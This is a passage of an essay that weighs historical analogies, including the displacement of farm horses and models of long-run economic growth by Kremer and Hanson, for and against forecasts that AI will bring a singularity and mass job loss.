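Until somebody runs experiments like these, most people will go on judging the singularity by comparing AI with earlier machines. Laid out step by step, the comparison is an argument:

1. When machines took over people's work, those people or their children found other work that machines couldn't do.
2. The machines spread slowly enough for workers, firms and laws to adjust.
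3. People stayed in charge of invention, so technology improved only as fast as human minds could improve it.
4. AI resembles earlier machines in all these ways.
5. So people will absorb AI as they absorbed the others.

Steps 1 to 3 describe the last two centuries fairly well, though a handloom weaver would have disputed the first two. The conclusion depends on step 4, and AI could resemble earlier machines in one way but not in another.

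### False alarms

Some people think the argument hardly needs checking, because extraordinary predictions usually fail. Williams writes that "crazy things rarely happen" and that a forecast of the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years needs unusually strong evidence. He considers this a reason for doubt even before looking at AI itself.

People have also often believed that their own technology was the exception. Brynjolfsson and McAfee observe in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that every burst of technological progress since the Luddites has brought a new wave of worry about mass unemployment. In 1904, the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling. He turned this into a "Law of Acceleration" and later extended it to human thought. He calculated that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest,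 a deadline that passed a year before von Foerster's.

An article in Commonweal responds to the record of failed predictions with the story of the boy who cried wolf, in which a wolf does eventually come. Repeated false alarms are much better evidence that the boy is unreliable than that there is no wolf. They should still lower the initial estimate that a new alarm is right, but by less if it has a different cause. Adams had a curve for coal but did not explain how coal would speed up thinking. Forecasters today can point to AI systems that write most of the code at the companies building their successors.

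### How singularity arguments treat history

The story about Adams comes from *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), by Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University. They argue that people who disagree about AI's future mostly disagree about history rather than about machines. They call those who expect AI to bring about a transformation "transformationalists", and distinguish those who think it inevitable, such as Kurzweil, from those who think it merely likely, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Some sceptics reject long-range forecasting altogether, while others make the same kind of forecast but use a different curve.

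Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose data he used, have long disagreed about whether progress as a whole will keep accelerating. Individual technologies tend to follow an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Kurzweil says each S-curve gives way to a steeper one, so that progress as a whole stays exponential. Modis says progress as a whole also follows an S-curve, and that we are somewhere near the middle. An exponential curve and an S-curve look almost identical until growth begins to slow, so centuries of data can fit both. Predicting that growth will level off is not necessarily a safer forecast. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72 percent. By the time Fisher and Severini wrote, about 92 percent of Americans were online.

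Fisher and Severini sort possible futures by whether innovations arrive faster than bottlenecks to further innovation. If they do, progress snowballs, and if they don't, it stagnates or stays steady. Fisher and Severini think questions like this "may never be fully answerable". That seems too pessimistic, because this one is close to the empirical question of whether r is above 1. The existing estimates of r are poor, but more data could improve them.

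They say a believer must show, among other things, that history follows much the same pattern over the very long term. Like Nordmann's objection to curves, this requirement is a problem for Kurzweil's argument but hardly affects Good's.

They are more convincing about the effect of believing that superintelligence is inevitable. A company that believes this has a reason to develop it before its rivals do. If superintelligence does become inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Such a race also makes it less likely that anyone will wait for the rest of society to adjust.

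### The refuge, and the horses that had none

When telephone exchanges were mechanized, young women who would have been operators could become typists, because the new machines couldn't type. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that AI leaves people no such alternative. If AI can do everything better than a person, and each job goes to whoever does it better, then AI will take any new jobs it creates as well as the existing ones.

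The logic is sound, but both assumptions are open to question. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from operating. Similarly, it could be profitable to leave some work to people even if AI did all of it better, as long as computing power was scarce and had more valuable uses. This principle, which economists call comparative advantage, implies that people would still have useful work, but it doesn't guarantee that their pay would cover their food.

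That is roughly what happened to working horses. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, reported the numbers for the United States Department of Agriculture:

| Year | Horses and mules on American farms | Change since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Almost 26 million | – |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | −44% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | −46% |
| 1958 | 3.3 million | −57% |

The 1920 figure was close to the all-time peak, although steam engines had been at work for well over a century. Anyone judging from that century would have concluded that machines did not displace horses. Just after the First World War, only 3.6 percent of American farms had a tractor, and most people could not conceive of modern farming without working horses, according to Small Farmer's Journal's *Book Review Mule South to Tractor South*. This was also a failure of imagination, by people who expected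 continuity.

By 1956 there was about one tractor per farm. Two thirds of the farms that still worked horses and mules used them on fewer than ten days a year. Slaughterhouses turned 49 percent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms that year into animal food, mostly for dogs and cats.

The economist Wassily Leontief thought human workers might be replaced by machines, as horses were. *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016) recounts that cutting horses' oat rations would only have delayed their replacement by tractors. The comparison responds to the common argument that wages would fall until people were worth hiring again. For some jobs that mules did, a tractor could save up to half the operating cost per acre, and farmers could cut a mule's feed only so far.

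Most economists reject the comparison between people and horses. The obvious objection is that horses had no money and could not vote. Leontief himself joked that if horses could have joined a political party, Congress might have voted them some funds. In a passage reprinted in DeLong's *Must-Read* (2015), Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that people can own capital and vote for policies that protect them. Brynjolfsson (2017) adds that human wants are endless and that "humans can revolt".

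These differences matter, but they don't all protect people in the same way. Because people's wants are endless, there will always be more to make, but people may not be the ones making it, and they need an income to buy it. Owning capital could provide that income, but Brynjolfsson and McAfee concede that a small share of people own most of it. Fast growth does nothing for someone who has no shares or land. Voting is probably the best protection, and most Luddites didn't have it. It could keep people comfortable even if nobody needed their work, provided that governments act in time and can tax whoever owns the machines.

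*You are not a horse*, an economist's reply, objects that horses basically had one job. It adds that if demand for human labour fell to zero, no money spent anywhere could go to a human worker, whether a designer, a driver or a cleaner. That is hard to imagine, but demand for horses never fell to zero either. In 1956, when horses and mules had already lost most of their place in the economy, about a third of American farms still used one for at least a day's work. A fall of that size in demand for human labour would be disastrous for most workers.

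People could plausibly keep some kinds of work. theahura accepts that people will always want some things made by humans, but compares this to tourists buying hand-carved souvenirs and calls it a rounding error. He offers no figures, and the comparison leaves out nursing, teaching and sport. People still pay to watch humans play chess, though computers have been better at it for decades. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu suggested that people could also keep tasks where nobody can define a good outcome. AI has to copy people at these tasks, and he argued that learning from humans "will not lead to better than human performance". AI's recent proofs don't refute him, because a computer can check a proof but can't check whether a manager handled a quarrel well.

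People can still find work that machines haven't taken over, since American unemployment is about 4 percent. But AI has started completing whole freelance projects, and low unemployment now doesn't mean that demand for workers will last. Horses were still numerous in 1920, before cars and tractors replaced most of them.

### Who controls the pace

American farms gave up horses over about forty years. Farmers could shrink their herds by breeding fewer foals, much as young women adjusted to mechanical telephone switching by not becoming operators. When change is that slow, a society can adjust one generation at a time.

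Institutions can still slow the use of AI in the same way, which is a good reason to expect medicine and law to change gradually. They have much less control over AI research, where a company can start using its own system the day it is built. Institutional delay is therefore better evidence against a sudden transformation of daily life than against a sudden improvement in AI.

Reliance on people to direct invention has also slowed it. Technologies have always helped improve themselves. Workshops use machine tools to make better machine tools, and engineers have used computers to design chips for decades. Hanson, an economist, acknowledges in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that increasingly capable machines have aided people for centuries without setting off an explosion. He attributes much of this to diminishing returns. For example, computers doubled in power for the same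 money every couple of years, but this made little difference to someone typing a letter.

Research problems get harder over time. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Chip companies kept up their pace by hiring more engineers, who take more than twenty years to raise and educate. Faster computers helped these engineers but couldn't replace them. Chip design is therefore a good precedent for AI that assists researchers, but a poor one for AI that does all their work.

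Real AI research is somewhere between the two. METR found that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That finding is more directly relevant to this step than the history of looms or tractors. But people still set the direction of the research, and nobody has yet observed how it would go without them.

Hanson explains why centuries of gradual change might not continue by comparing tasks to a landscape and machines to a rising sea. The tasks people do best are on high ground. On a slope, each rise covers a little more land, but if the sea reaches a wide plateau, the next small rise covers all of it. He expected a plateau because he thought the first human-level machines would be copies of human brains, about as good as people at nearly everything. The AI that arrived is much more uneven. It proves famous theorems and still fails at some ordinary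 debugging. This unevenness looks more like hills and valleys than a plateau, which suggests that machines will become able to do human work in stages.

### Two ways to count the past

A forecaster who wants a numerical estimate has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases that seem similar enough to count. For machines that improve themselves, the estimate depends heavily on that choice.

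One can treat AI as another great invention, like the telegraph, the car or plastics. These had large effects, but none produced a lasting jump in the growth rate of the world economy. According to IEEE Spectrum, growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, and no single technology had much visible effect on it.

The other option is to look for occasions when the growth rate itself changed. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined two old ideas to explain why growth sped up over most of history. More people means more potential inventors, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. But for most of history, better technology produced more people rather than richer ones. Together these give

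growth rate of population = g × N / (1 − α)

where N is the number of people, g is how inventive each of them is, and α measures how much extra output extra workers can get from the same land. If N doubles, so does the growth rate. This is hyperbolic growth, the same pattern von Foerster found.

The estimates fit fairly well. Population grew by about 0.0045 percent a year around 10,000 BC, when there were 4 million people, by 0.33 percent in 1700, when there were 610 million, and by 2 percent in 1960, when there were 3 billion. Kremer also found a natural experiment in the rising seas that separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 their levels of technology were in the same order as their land areas, from the Old World down to Flinders Island, where the people had died out. If size made no difference, the chance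 of that order would be 1 in 120. But larger regions also had more plants and animals worth domesticating, so the number of inventors may not be the whole explanation.

The acceleration ended when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restart it, with computers taking the place of the extra people, because the supply of computers doesn't depend on how many children families choose to have. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, concludes that economics gives no good reason to rule out transformative AI this century.

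Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes the same history as a few long periods of steady growth with sudden jumps between them. The figures come from the version of his model that he prefers:

| Economy | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 145 times |
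| Next, if the pattern holds | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | About 145 to 250 times |

Each jump also took less time than output had been taking to double. Farming took over within a few thousand years and industry within a few centuries. A third jump on this pattern would take only years, so these precedents count against the idea that change is always slow enough to adjust to.

A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much the choice of cases matters. It estimates the chance that the next case will be a success as the number of past successes plus one, divided by the number of past cases plus two. If there have been twenty great inventions and none permanently raised the growth rate, the chance that the next one will is 1 in 22, or under 5 percent. If two economic eras have ended and both gave way to much faster growth, the chance that ours will do the same is 3 in 4. A sceptic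 and a believer could each do the arithmetic correctly and find support for their view, although the two estimates answer slightly different questions and the second has no date attached.

### A pattern with two examples

A rule that derives 75 percent from two cases deserves suspicion. Hanson's table has only two jumps between human economies, and he adds the growth of animal brains to get a third. Two jumps of roughly similar size are too few to tell whether the pattern reflects a law of economic growth or a coincidence. Historians also treated farming and industry as separate eras because growth changed there, so a jump at each boundary is unsurprising.

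Hanson's estimates depend heavily on the equation, too. He fitted another version to the same data, in which industrial output doubles every 15 years. If growth sped up again by as much as it has before, that version would put the next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. His dates for the end of the industrial era were just as uncertain. It would have ended in 1976 or 1996 if it had lasted for as many doublings as the hunting or farming era, while other ways of counting gave dates between 2067 and 2120.

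One part of his preferred model can already be tested. The model put the halfway point of the shift from farming to industry in 2020, when its equation implies growth of about 5.5 percent a year, enough to double output in twelve or thirteen years. Growth should have sped up as 2020 approached. Instead, *Hyperbolic growth* lists a doubling that took 15 years and ended in 1975, then one that took 20, and a still slower pace after that. Because the model has so far failed to predict growth in the current era, its forecast for the next one is less credible.

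The early data may not support any pattern. Ben Garfinkel examined them in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) and traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He found very little evidence that growth had been accelerating steadily before the Industrial Revolution, which may have been a one-time event. Paul Christiano replied in a comment that growth clearly did accelerate continuously after 1500, when the data are better, and that a model of growth as a few separate jumps fits this period very badly.

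David Roodman, who built a model of accelerating growth with random shocks, pointed out in the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that evidence against Kremer's exact equation doesn't rule out a singularity. A growth rate that rises less steeply with the size of the economy can also produce one. But his own model, fitted to data up to 1700, assigned only about a 10 percent chance to output being as high as it actually was in 1820. He therefore takes seriously the possibility that growth accelerates in episodes and that all the episodes are in the past.

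AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether forecasters should give more weight to the very long acceleration in growth or to the recent slowdown. The Industrial Revolution shows that an economy's growth rate can rise enormously and stay high, but one such event isn't enough to estimate how often that happens.

Whether AI changes the economy as plastics did or as farming did depends on what it can do. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes to wages, according to IEEE Spectrum, so a machine that could replace human labor in general would affect nearly the whole economy, whereas better mining or cheaper energy affects a small part of it. To judge whether AI is such a machine, a forecaster can start with an estimate from history, but should then revise it substantially using measurements of what AI systems do at work and in the laboratory.

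### Forecasting what nobody can build

In a video clip from the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi calls claims that AI is likely to become smarter than us by 2030 "completely baseless". She says the forecast relies on machines building machines smarter than people, but nobody can say exactly what operations they would have to carry out. She argues that anyone who knew would already have built such a machine, and concludes that there is no rational basis for concern.

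Olle Häggström, who works at the same institute, replies in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026) that nothing in this argument is specific to AI. Nobody knows in detail how to build any technology that doesn't yet exist, so the argument would rule out thinking ahead about all of them. It would also rule out forecasting economic growth, since most future growth will come from technologies nobody has invented. He also points to the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, the day after Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", which was the right judgment by Hattiangadi's standard.

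Häggström adds that trial and error has served people well because others could learn from an inventor's fatal crash. He thinks a superintelligence that didn't share human values might leave no survivors to learn from the mistake.

He is right about the argument as she states it. The argument also suits AI especially badly, because engineers still can't list the operations their existing systems use to prove theorems.

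Häggström's examples give less support to predictions of a specific year. One of them, Szilard and Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, came after the discovery of fission, when physicists already understood much of the mechanism. In 1933 Szilard had the right idea, but he didn't know which element would sustain a chain reaction, and he couldn't have worked out that the first chain reaction would run in 1942. People who predict superintelligence by 2030 have trends to extrapolate, which Szilard lacked, but like him they don't know how many discoveries are still missing.
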